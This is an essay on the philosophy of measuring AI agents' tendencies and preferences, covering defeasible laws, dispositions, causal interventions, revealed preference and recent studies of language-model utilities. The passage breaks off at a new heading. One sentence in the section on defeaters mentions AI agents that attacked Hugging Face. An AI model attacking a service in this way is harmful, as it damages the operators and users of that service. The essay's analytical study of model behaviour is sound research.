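Earman and colleagues think the worst problem with hedged laws is that nobody can test them. To test a hypothesis, we have to derive a prediction from it, usually with the help of other assumptions. Suppose the hypothesis is that, other things equal, the model takes the larger payment, and we know that one job pays more. We still can't predict that the model will take that job, or even how likely it is to do so, because other things might not be equal.

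We could add the assumption that nothing interferes, but we still wouldn't be testing a hedged law. If we can check whether anything interferes, we can write that condition into the claim and drop the hedge. If we can't, we can explain away any failed prediction by saying that something interfered.

In their view, collecting more evidence does not change this. We may find that two things go together in a large population, and we may be able to explain the cases where they don't. Each of these findings supports a precise claim, and adding "and other things equal, it is a law" gives us no further predictions. When an oncologist says that smoking causes cancer, other things equal, they think she is summarising such findings, for instance that smokers get lung cancer more often and that compounds in the smoke turn normal cells cancerous. Earman and Roberts's earlier paper describes hedged laws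 as "work in progress", a sign that scientists expect to find a related, more exact claim.

Lange replies that an open-ended hedge can have a definite meaning. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002) uses the example of the eighteenth-century British navy, where a man had to be an aristocrat to become an officer, unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, there was fraud, he had been especially gallant as a sailor, "or something like that". We can tell from these examples roughly what else would count as an exception. Lange contrasts this with someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and, after each failure, adds an exception for that track or that day of the week. He thinks scientists are in a different position from the runner because their training gives them a shared understanding of which factors count as interference.

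Earman and Roberts had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They replied that a whole scientific community could quietly change its mind about what counts as interference as the data come in, and its agreement would not make the test fair. This worry seems especially relevant to research on language models, which is too new to have much settled practice.

Their objection has less force against the claim that a higher payment makes the model more likely to take a job when everything else stays the same. That claim yields a prediction that a randomised experiment can test. A researcher who studies one model also doesn't need a law of nature. If she can check for interference, she loses nothing by replacing the hedge in her claim with that check. Earman and Roberts also require that scientists not be able to produce exceptions to a hedged law at will. The researcher can write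 a harmful offer whenever she likes, so under this rule the claim itself has to mention harm.

### Naming the defeaters in advance

This suggests a usable standard for claims about what a model tends to do. Before seeing the model's choices, whoever makes the claim should name the defeaters, meaning the conditions that would keep the tendency from showing. It should also be possible to detect these conditions without looking at the choices.

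The researcher might write down that a higher payment makes the model more likely to take a job, that it takes the larger payment in at least 90% of harmless cases, and that harm to a user lowers that rate to below 20%. People who see only the job descriptions then sort the jobs into harmful and harmless. Her claim would fail if randomly changing the payment made no difference to the model's choices, if the model turned down a third of the harmless offers, or if it accepted most of the harmful ones.

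She may still discover new defeaters. Suppose the ten harmless offers that the model turned down all came from gambling companies. She can add gambling to her list, but she needs to test the revised claim on new offers, because she got the idea from those ten refusals.

The model's own explanation of a refusal is not good evidence of a defeater, since it might mention harm whatever the real reason was. The raters' judgement can also mislead, because the model may miss a harm that they notice or suspect one where they see none. The agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly expected a check that apparently did not exist. The researcher can allow for this by describing each job to the model in a separate conversation, without mentioning payment, and asking whether the job would harm anyone. If the model refuses well-paid jobs it rated harmless about as often as well-paid jobs it rated harmful,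 she has named the wrong defeater.

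## When a tendency counts as a cause

A researcher who names the defeaters in advance can test her claim, but she has not yet said what sort of thing the tendency is. Philosophers would usually call it a disposition, a property by which a thing would behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, even before anyone has offered it work, an AI agent might be disposed to take the better-paid of two jobs.

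### Finks and masks

The simplest definition of a disposition is the conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when given the stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among those who accepted this analysis.

The definition fails if the stimulus also changes the thing. In 1994, C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a device, the "electro-fink", that makes the wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but it would not conduct electricity if something did. A disposition that vanishes when triggered is called finkish. David Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit breaker is a real device of nearly this kind, because it cuts the current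 before it has flowed long enough to kill anyone.

A mask, or antidote, blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. For example, packing material stops a glass from breaking when someone drops the box, but the glass is still just as fragile.

An AI agent's tendency can be finkish or masked. Suppose an agent takes the better-paid job in 90% of harmless offers, and its operator wants to prevent this. The operator could install software that reads each offer before the model does. Whenever the payments differ, the software swaps in a second set of weights, trained to ignore payment, then restores the original weights afterwards. The original model's tendency to choose better-paid jobs is then finkish. Alternatively, the operator could keep the original weights running and cancel every acceptance of a better-paid job before the client receives it. The tendency is then masked,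 since the model still picks the job and writes the acceptance.

A researcher who counted only completed jobs would find no leaning towards money in either case, and would wrongly predict what happens when someone copies the original weights and runs them without the software. She could discover the mask by reading the model's cancelled messages, but to discover the fink she would have to test the original weights separately.

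It is also possible to infer a tendency that isn't there. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but whenever anyone strikes it, someone who hates the sound it makes tears it apart. Similarly, a model that is indifferent to payment could take the better-paid job every time because the operator has added a line to each prompt telling it to.

In Lewis's repaired definition, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property (one that does not depend on its surroundings) that would, together with the blow, cause it to break if the glass kept the property for long enough. He called that property the causal basis of the disposition. This handles the finkish agent, because the definition has us imagine that the original weights stay in place. Schlosser notes in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that it does not handle masks,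 because the packed glass keeps its structure and still does not break. Lewis responded by making the stimulus more specific, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*. According to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021), no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

Random sampling requires another change to the conditional. In *Minkish dispositions*, the philosopher Alan Hájek discusses dispositions that a thing might fail to display even when the stimulus comes. An agent that takes the better-paid job with probability 0.9 has such a disposition. For this agent, the conditional should be about the probability of a choice rather than the choice itself.

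Even without a perfect definition, these cases help to separate two questions about a defeater. Does the model keep the property that underlies the tendency, and does that property still make a difference to the choice? A fink removes the property. A defeater that leaves the property in place may outweigh it or stop it from making any difference.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some philosophers also define a model's capabilities with a conditional. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) has as its core proposal, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model that refuses every question about picking locks will score zero on a test of lock-picking, but it may still have the capability, because it never tried. Anyone who applies this definition has to specify what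 counts as trying in a language model.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) offers a descriptive alternative, calling a capability "a regularity in model behavior" across groups of similar test items. By that definition, the model that always refuses lacks the capability. This may be good enough for deciding what to train a model on next, the paper's subject, but it is a poor guide to the harm a model could do once someone gets around its refusals.

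A claim about a tendency describes what a model would do in a situation, given whatever leads it to try one thing rather than another. The claim is not conditional on the model trying to do that thing.

### Capacities and vectors

In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), Cartwright says aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, meaning that it contributes to relief even when something else keeps the headache going.

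One of Cartwright's examples, which comes from Germund Hesslow, is the contraceptive pill. The pill can cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause them too. Depending on how common pregnancy would otherwise be, women who take the pill may have more clots than other women, fewer, or the same number. Cartwright holds that the pill has both a capacity to cause clots and a capacity to prevent them. Comparing women who are alike in whether they become pregnant would reveal the capacity to cause clots, even if the overall rates were equal.

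In *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011), Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum draw causes as vectors, arrows whose direction shows which outcome a cause pushes towards and whose length shows how strongly. If a room has a heater on and a window open, one arrow points towards "warmer" and the other towards "colder", and their sum gives the overall effect. When the arrows balance, the temperature stays the same, but both causes are still acting, and the room would cool if someone turned off the heater. Mumford and Anjum also think that causes never guarantee their effects, because an opposing cause could always be added, which fits the idea of a defeasible tendency well. A model that chooses each of two options half the time might have no tendency towards either, or it might have several strong ones that cancel out.

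But causes do not always add up like this. Cartwright gave the example of an acid poison and an alkaline poison. Either may kill a person who swallows it, but someone who swallows both may survive, because the poisons neutralise each other. Mumford and Anjum accept that some powers combine in more complicated ways than addition. In her earlier work, Cartwright even doubted that component forces are real when several act on a body at once, since only the total force moves it. So when the agent turns money down, we need evidence that its attraction to money is still having some effect, and drawing an arrow for the attraction does not provide it.

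### Woodward's test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it doesn't cause the storm, because pushing the needle down would not produce one. The intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although we have no way of altering it.

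The change must meet four conditions to count as an intervention. If X is the payment for a job and Y is whether the agent takes it, they are roughly as follows:

1. The intervention alone sets the payment. A random number generator could do this, so that clients no longer decide what to offer.
2. The intervention affects the choice only through the payment. Adding "Urgent! Big bonus!" to the offer would break this condition, because the change of tone might matter too.
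3. Nothing that affects the choice by another route also determines the intervention. The researcher should not raise payments only on days when the operator is running a newer model.
4. Other causes of the choice, such as harm to a user, stay as they were.

These conditions explain why watching the marketplace is not enough to show how payment affects the agent's choices. Clients with harmful jobs may have to offer more money, so the agent might turn down well-paid jobs more often than badly paid ones, even if raising the payment for any given job would make the agent more likely to take it. Watching the marketplace gives us P(Y | X = x), the probability that the agent takes a job given that we *observe* payment x. The causal claim is about P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability that it takes the job if we *set* the payment to x.

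If X has an effect in even one background, it is a cause in that background. Woodward treats stability across backgrounds as a separate property that comes in degrees. If payment affects the agent's choices only when the job involves spreadsheets and the offer is in English, it is still a cause of those choices but is of little use for predicting others.

Finding no overall effect of X on Y doesn't show that X has no influence on Y, because X may affect Y by two routes that cancel out. Suppose that doubling the payment for a job adds 1 to the log-odds that a model takes it, but also makes the model more likely to treat the offer as a scam, which subtracts 1. Doubling the payment then has no overall effect. If the researcher has every prompt confirm that the client is genuine, so that the payment no longer affects whether the model treats the offer as a scam, doubling it should add 1 to the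 log-odds. The contraceptive pill is a similar case, because it can cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Woodward would say that the payment is a direct cause of the choice, but not a total cause.

### Causes in the prompt and causes in the system

When a glass breaks, the blow and the structure of the glass both help cause the break. When an AI agent takes a job, the corresponding causes are something in the prompt, such as the pay offered, and a property of the model that makes it respond to that. People often present evidence about the prompt as if it settled what the model is like.

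To intervene on the prompt, the researcher changes the payment amount and keeps the model and the rest of the text the same. To intervene on the system, she keeps the prompt the same and changes something inside the model. She could train a copy of the model to be less sensitive to payment, or alter its activations while it runs, as steering experiments do. Comparing two models from different developers is a much weaker test, because they differ in billions of weights as well as in how they respond to money.

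A prompt can affect a model's output only through the weights. So if changing the payment changes the agent's choice, the model must have some property that makes it respond to the payment. But several different properties could produce this result. The agent might be attracted to credits, it might infer that its operator wants it to earn as much as possible, or it might be imitating freelancers in its training text. A researcher could add a line to the prompt saying that the operator gains nothing from the payments. If the effect then disappears, the agent was probably acting on a guess about what its operator wanted.

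A tendency may also belong to the model and the prompt together. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, describe a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. The assembled circuit is disposed to light a bulb, but none of its parts is. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and argue that it likewise belongs to an agent in its context rather than to the agent alone. If an agent seeks credits only when its prompt contains the line "you want as many credits as possible", the tendency to seek credits seems to belong to the agent and the prompt together.

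Lewis thought that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. This applies easily to language models, because operators routinely run many copies of the same weights. A copy with the line in its prompt and a copy without it share the disposition to seek credits when told to want them, but only the first is seeking credits. This doesn't really conflict with Barack and Jaegle, as long as we say which system a claim is about.

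An intervention on the system is also harder to specify than a change in an amount. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with the claim that obesity shortens lives, because people can lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery, with different effects on their health. The instruction "remove the model's preference for credits" is equally vague. One procedure might make the model ignore amounts, and another might make it refuse all paid work. Someone who claims that the preference caused a choice should say which change they mean.

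### Outweighed or switched off

Suppose an agent has to choose between two plans for finishing a job, Plan A and Plan B. To begin with, it is equally likely to choose either, so the odds of Plan A are 1. Three factors can change them:

- If Plan A brings the agent more computing credits, the odds of choosing it are multiplied by 9. The probability rises from 50% to 90%.
- If Plan A would delete some of a user's files, the harm divides the odds by 6.
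- Plan A costs the operator slightly more, which the agent ignores unless the prompt tells it to be frugal. That instruction divides the odds by 3.

With all three factors present, the odds that the agent chooses the plan with more credits are 9 ÷ 6 ÷ 3 = 0.5, a probability of 33%, so it chooses the plan with fewer credits two times out of three. In log-odds, the sum is 2.20 − 1.79 − 1.10 = −0.69.

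The researcher now removes the extra credits and changes nothing else. The odds of Plan A fall to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%. In 200 runs of each version, she would expect the system to choose Plan A about 67 times with the credits and about 11 times without them. The other two factors outweigh the attraction to credits, but that attraction still makes Plan A about six times as likely as it would otherwise be.

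In a different agent, the tendency might switch off whenever a plan would harm a user, so that credits would then make no difference. The table gives the probability of Plan A for both agents, assuming they are otherwise the same.

| Other factors present | No extra credits (either agent) | Extra credits, harm outweighs | Extra credits, harm switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 90% |
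| Instruction to be frugal | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Harm to a user | 14% | 60% | 14% |
| Both | 5% | 33% | 5% |

A rate of 33% could also come from an agent on which credits have no effect when harm is involved, if harm and the instruction together only halved the odds. This agent's rate would stay at 33% if the researcher removed the credits.

Whether the effect of the credits differs between rows also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the column where harm outweighs the credits, the credits change the odds by a factor of 9 in every row, but their effect in percentage points ranges from 28 in the bottom row to 50 in the row for frugality. Someone comparing only percentages might wrongly conclude that the instruction to be frugal makes credits more attractive.

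One reason to use log-odds for language models is that a model calculates a score for each possible next token, and at the standard sampling setting, the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores. But the calculation that produces the scores is far from a simple sum, so the effects of separate influences may not add up. To test whether they do, the researcher can estimate the baseline and the three effects from the four conditions with at most one factor present, and then predict the other four. For credits and harm together, the prediction is 60%. A result near 14% would suggest that harm switches the tendency off. A result of 30% would mean that credits multiply the odds by only about 2.6 when harm is present, so harm weakens the tendency without removing it.

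An outweighed tendency can look switched off for two practical reasons. First, if the software always takes the most probable answer, chances of 33% and 5% look the same, so the researcher has to sample the answers or read the probabilities directly. Second, the defeater may be very strong. If harm divided the odds by 10,000, the chance of choosing Plan A would be about 0.09% with the credits and 0.01% without them, and a thousand runs of each version would probably not show the difference.

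### Whether a disposition explains anything

A character in a Molière play explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to put people to sleep. The explanation "The agent took the better-paid job because it tends to take better-paid jobs" sounds just as empty.

A tendency to behave in some way is a poor explanation of that behaviour, but it rules some things out. If a patient fell asleep because opium has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, then boredom alone was not the cause. If an agent chose a job because it tends to take better-paid jobs, then its choice was not due to the order of the options. This explanation would be more informative if other evidence supported it, such as the effect of changing the payment in a different task, but it would still not explain how the tendency works.

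Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson made a more serious objection in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. They argued that every disposition has a causal basis. When someone strikes a fragile glass, the structure of the glass and the blow are together enough to cause the breaking. But fragility is not the same property as that structure, because an irregular arrangement of atoms makes some things fragile, while weak bonds between molecules make others fragile. Since the structure and the blow are enough to cause the breaking, they concluded that "the disposition does nothing".

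The argument also applies to language models. Two models with different weights could both tend to take better-paid jobs, so the tendency is not identical to either set of weights. In each model, the weights, the prompt and the random draw are enough to produce the choice, so the tendency seems to play no part in causing it.

One can resist the argument in several places. David Armstrong identified each disposition with its causal basis, so that the fragility of a particular glass is its structure. The drawback is that fragility then becomes a different property in different things. Jonathan Schaffer held that an effect can have more than one sufficient cause at a time. For example, when a large rock breaks a window, each half might have been enough to break it.

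Jackson himself later developed a more useful reply with Philip Pettit, called program explanation. Suppose that boiling water cracks a sealed flask. The molecules that hit the glass where it cracked did the damage, and the temperature of the water did not hit anything. But the high temperature made it almost certain that some molecules would hit the glass hard enough to crack it, so it explains the crack. We also learn from the temperature that the flask would have cracked even if other molecules had hit it, which a list of the actual collisions leaves out. Jackson and Pettit compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that a machine will produce a result while the circuits do the physical work.

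On Jackson and Pettit's account, an agent's tendency to take better-paid jobs can explain its choice by ensuring that something inside it makes that choice more likely. The explanation would still hold if a developer retrained the agent so that a different mechanism had the same effect. They concede that the underlying mechanism, not the tendency itself, produces the behaviour. This is compatible with the causal view, which requires only that a tendency rest on a feature that helps to produce behaviour.

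A more serious problem for the causal view is that the pattern may have no single basis. The agent might favour well-paid programming jobs because it imitates freelancers in its training text, and well-paid customer-service jobs because it infers that its operator wants revenue. Every choice would then have a cause inside the model, and the agent would indeed tend to take better-paid jobs. But "the tendency" would name two unrelated mechanisms, and changing one would not change the other. That would be close to what the descriptive view claims.

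### Tests for a causal claim

These considerations suggest six tests for a claim that a tendency helps to cause a model's behaviour. Four of them require changes only to the prompt, and someone who holds the descriptive view could accept a positive result in all four:

- Changing the relevant factor at random, and nothing else, changes how often the model makes the choice.
- The effect keeps its direction, and roughly its size in log-odds, when the wording, the order of the options and the task change.
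- When a defeater is present, adding and removing the factor has the result that the claim predicts, which is a continuing effect if the defeater outweighs the tendency and none if it switches the tendency off.
- The effects of factors measured one at a time, together with a stated rule for combining them, predict what the model does when several are present.

The other two require a change inside the model, and a positive result in both would be hard to reconcile with the descriptive view:

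- Weakening or strengthening a specified internal feature, with the prompt held fixed, changes the choice without damaging unrelated abilities.
- The same internal change also alters the model's behaviour in other situations where the tendency should matter.

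## The view that preferences only describe behaviour

Economists have long described choices without making claims about the mind that makes them. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson set out to explain demand from purchases alone. If a shopper buys a basket of apples when she could have afforded a basket of pears, she reveals that she prefers the apples. The theory requires only that she be consistent, meaning that she doesn't buy the pears on another day when she could have afforded the apples.

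The same method works for an AI agent. Suppose it picks programming jobs over translation, translation over data entry, and programming over data entry. If we assume that the agent always takes the job with the higher number, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 reproduce these choices, and so do 100, 7 and −4. These numbers are a fitted utility, and we can fit them without finding them inside the agent. The method would fail if the agent picked data entry over programming and kept its other two choices, because no numbers can reproduce choices that form a cycle.

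On the descriptive view, a preference is only this kind of order in a system's choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a version of it in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economic models make predictions about choices, so discoveries about the brain can neither support nor refute them. If the same argument applied to language models, experiments on a model's activations would provide no evidence about what it prefers.

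This view lets us compare a person, a firm and a language model without assuming that they share a mechanism. And if two models would choose alike in every possible situation, a customer who uses them has little reason to care what happens inside. But the customer has only a record of some choices, and two models with the same record may differ on the next one. Gul and Pesendorfer can rightly reply that economists also test economic models on new choices. But when the stakes are high, waiting for new choices is a risky way to find out how a language model behaves.

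### Choices depend on beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects the idea that choices define preferences. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he treats preferences as comparative evaluations that, together with beliefs, cause choices. Romeo kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead, even though he would prefer a life with her to death. Similarly, an agent may turn down a job for 50 credits and take one for 40 because it expects the first client not to pay. An observer who is wrong about the agent's beliefs could wrongly conclude that it prefers fewer credits.

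In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue more generally for mentalism, the view that preferences are mental states. They distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Physicists infer electrons from instrument readings without thinking that electrons are readings. If the best theory of someone's choices includes preferences as inner states, we have some reason to believe in those states, at least until a better theory comes along. For language models, it is not yet clear which theory is best. A theory on which the model imitates people who want money might predict its choices as well as one on which the model itself wants money.

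Francesco Guala takes a middle position in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019). He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many causal bases. One shopper may buy the cheaper brand out of habit and another after careful calculation, and both prefer it. This would explain why economists see no need to specify the causal bases of preferences.

Guala's position fits language models well. It allows for beliefs, and it covers choices that nobody has observed, which a bare record of choices does not. It also sets few conditions for having a preference. Guala could say that the agent from earlier, which took well-paid jobs through two unrelated mechanisms, has one preference with two bases. Someone who expects a preference to be a single inner state would have to say that the agent has two preferences, or none.

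### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's work offers the best answer to the charge that the descriptive view makes preferences unreal. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. People often do this with chess computers, because working out the next move from the circuits would take too long. In one of Dennett's examples, a programmer says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description is true and useful for beating the program, even though no line of its code contains anything like that instruction. The habit results from many other rules working together.

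In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that such descriptions are more than a convenience. A pattern in some data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every item, even if the data are very noisy. For example, recording each of the model's 200 choices between two amounts of credit takes 200 bits (yes-or-no answers). If the model took the larger amount 180 times, the record can instead state the rule that it takes the larger amount and list the exceptions, which takes about 94 bits plus a few for the rule. If the model had chosen at random, the rule would save nothing. Someone who predicted every choice from the weights but never noticed the rule would miss something real about the model.

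More than one pattern can meet this standard. For example, "it takes the larger amount" and "it takes the first amount" may shorten the record equally until the researcher swaps the order of the options. Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no deeper fact to settle which is right.

### One policy, many preferences

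A system's behaviour depends both on what it wants and on how it turns those wants into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for a machine that tries to learn what a human wants. A policy, in their terms, is the complete rule for what a person does in each situation. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which includes all of the person's biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy. Their observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer cannot help.

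Their result applies equally to an AI agent. Suppose that an agent takes the better-paid of two jobs, except when the difference is less than 5 credits, in which case it takes whichever job comes first. At least four explanations fit its behaviour perfectly:

- The agent wants credits, but it has a bias towards the first job that takes over when the pay is similar.
- The agent wants to avoid credits, but its planner picks the job that it wants least, with the same bias when the pay is similar.
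- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just follows the rule.
- The agent wants to do exactly what the rule prescribes in each situation, and it always succeeds.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Any reward function R is compatible with any policy, because the planner could be one that ignores R and always produces that policy.
2. Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats each reward function as if its signs were reversed. Giving −R to −p reverses the signs twice, so the result is the same policy as giving R to p. A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R therefore behave alike.
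3. One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward function. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so "wants to avoid credits and picks what it wants least" is about as simple as "wants credits".
4. Any planner and reward function together determine the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanations on which the agent wants nothing, or wants exactly what it does, add only a few lines of code to the policy. They are therefore close to the simplest possible.

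Simplicity therefore cannot be used to identify the sensible explanation, and may even count against it. Saying that the agent wants credits but has a bias requires deciding that taking the first of two similarly paid jobs is a mistake rather than a reasonable way to save effort. The agent's policy does not determine which it is, so the sensible explanation contains extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last point as a conjecture, supported by the complexity of human biases and by disagreement over what counts as rational. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because for any explanation one could invent a language in which it is the shortest.

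This seems to be the strongest argument for the descriptive view, but it shows only that behaviour can fit a want and its exact opposite equally well. That does not establish that there is no fact about which one the system has. Researchers can also inspect and change a model's weights and activations, and the two explanations predict different results for some of those changes. Improving the agent's planning without changing its wants would make it take the better-paid job every time if it wanted credits, and the worse-paid job if it wanted to avoid them. But nobody can improve the planning alone without knowing which part of the model does the planning, and a trained network may have no such part.

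### Fitting preferences and errors together

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add assumptions about how people plan. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so we must already share some such assumptions. For example, we might assume that people usually choose what they value more, and that their mistakes take a few familiar forms.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) applies this approach to language models. Three models each played three games with a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. In one game, the players could contribute tokens to a public good. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid a risk of losing tokens, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Each game lasted up to five rounds, and in each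 round the model chose a number from 0 to 10.

The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome according to the formula

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE,

up to a constant factor, where X is the model's own payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weight a measures altruism and q measures dislike of inequality. Five further numbers describe how choices fall short of maximising U. They cover how closely choices follow the values, how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action and how often it chooses at random.

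A low contribution could reflect little concern for the partner or poor planning, so Abels and colleagues estimated all of these numbers together. The fitted model predicted choices in scenarios left out of the fitting better than a version that fixed the preferences to match the prompt's instructions and fitted only the errors. It also did better on most measures than a version that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning.

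Without refitting, the fitted model usually predicted choices in a new game at least as accurately as a model of a perfect planner with the preferences given in the prompt. Parameters fitted to answers on 15 preference tests (ten established, five new) predicted those choices less accurately. When the prompt specified no preferences, all three AI models weighted their own payoff and their partner's about equally in the tests, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games.

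This is evidence against the idea that a fitted utility only summarises the choices used to fit it, but it is weaker evidence for inner preferences. The main comparisons are with restricted versions of the same model and with a perfect planner, not with a good statistical predictor that has no utility function. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together "does not establish a unique separation" between them. Some of the separation comes from assuming that the weights on payoffs and on the environment cannot be negative, and that the planner cannot favour options to which it assigns a lower value. These assumptions rule out an agent that wants to lose tokens and plans badly, regardless of the data.

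### Why every single-token choice fits a logit rule

Some of the apparent evidence for inner utilities comes from the way language models produce text. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that when a model has to answer with a single token, its choice always follows a formula that economists use for noisy choosers.

Write u(i) for the score, or logit, that the model gives token i. The software samples token i with probability

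P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the sum, so the log-odds of A over B are (u(A) − u(B))/τ.

Now imagine a person who has a utility u(i) for each option. Before choosing, she adds a random disturbance τε(i) to each utility, and she takes the option with the highest total. The disturbances ε(i) are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The probability that she takes option i follows in four steps:

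1. Suppose that the disturbance for option i has the value z. Option i beats option j if ε(j) is below z + (u(i) − u(j))/τ, which has probability exp(−exp(−z) · exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ)).
2. Because the disturbances are independent, the chance that option i beats all the others is the product of these probabilities. If K is the sum of exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ) over all options, including i itself, the product is exp(−(K − 1) · exp(−z)).
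3. To average over z, multiply by its density, exp(−z) · exp(−exp(−z)), and integrate. With t = exp(−z), this becomes the integral of exp(−Kt) from 0 to infinity, which is 1/K.
4. Writing out 1/K gives exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ), the same formula as for the language model.

The same formula describes a model picking one token and a person choosing with noisy utilities. This doesn't show what the model wants, because the formula holds whatever the scores mean. A model that completes "The capital of France is" prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" in this sense, and nobody would conclude that it gets more utility from Paris. Any set of positive probabilities fits the formula, because one can always set u(i) to τ times the logarithm of P(i).

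Evidence for a utility has to come from how the scores change between prompts. Buchanan and Foster assume that an option's score is a constant κ times its utility, plus an amount that is the same for every token in the prompt. This assumption could be false, for example if an investment's score depends on its label or on the other options.

### Risk aversion in twelve models

To test the assumption, Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models a choice between two portfolios, A and B, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ (a measure of how much the return varies). Seven have public weights, so they could read those models' scores directly. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated choice probabilities mainly from repeated answers. They showed each pair of portfolios in both orders to cancel out any preference for a label or position.

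They then fitted the utility V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ². β was positive for all twelve models, which means that they were averse to risk, and it ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. For example, a portfolio with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30% has a higher utility than one with 8% and 15% only if β is below about 0.0053. With position effects removed, the fitted values imply that Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio about 63% of the time and Ministral about 39%.

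The models did well on some tests of consistency. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk than the other, and few sets of three portfolios produced circular choices. But many models strongly favoured one label when the two portfolios were identical. Among the open models, position alone decided none of the choices where one portfolio was better in both respects, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

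The estimates also depended on wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the main prompt, 0.0058 with a reworded one and 0.00015, almost neutral towards risk, when the same numbers appeared in a compact format. In the example above, the sixtyfold drop from the highest β to the lowest raises the predicted chance of taking the riskier portfolio only from 47% to 52%, because this model responds weakly to both return and risk. The effect would be bigger if the portfolios differed more in risk. But for Gemma 4 31B, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three prompts. Asking four of the models to reason before answering raised β in two and lowered it in the other two, and made the position bias larger in all four.

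A proponent of the descriptive view can accept all of this. Gemma's choices between portfolios fit a utility function well once adjusted for position, and Llama's fit one only within a given prompt format. The word "innate" in the paper's title is harder to defend if changing a prompt's format nearly removes a model's aversion to risk.

Buchanan and Foster also trained a utility function into a model and checked whether their method could recover it. They adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B until the difference between its scores for A and B matched κ times the difference in utility, first with a target β of 0.0001 and then, in a separate run, with 0.0045. On new pairs of portfolios, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. These estimates are close to the targets, off by 13% and about 1%, but each differs from its target by several of the paper's standard errors.

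The result shows that the method can find a utility function when a model's choices follow one, and that developers can change a model's attitude to risk by changing its weights, with no instruction in the prompt. But the training rewarded the model for producing the right scores, so we can't tell from it whether the model computes anything like a utility to produce them. The trained models also became much less sensitive to the order of the options, but the training had penalised that sensitivity directly. A better test would be to ask the trained models about insurance or job offers, without mentioning portfolios. If the model trained towards higher risk aversion also bought more insurance, the change would look more like a general attitude to risk than a rule for comparing two pairs of percentages.

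### Traits as scores

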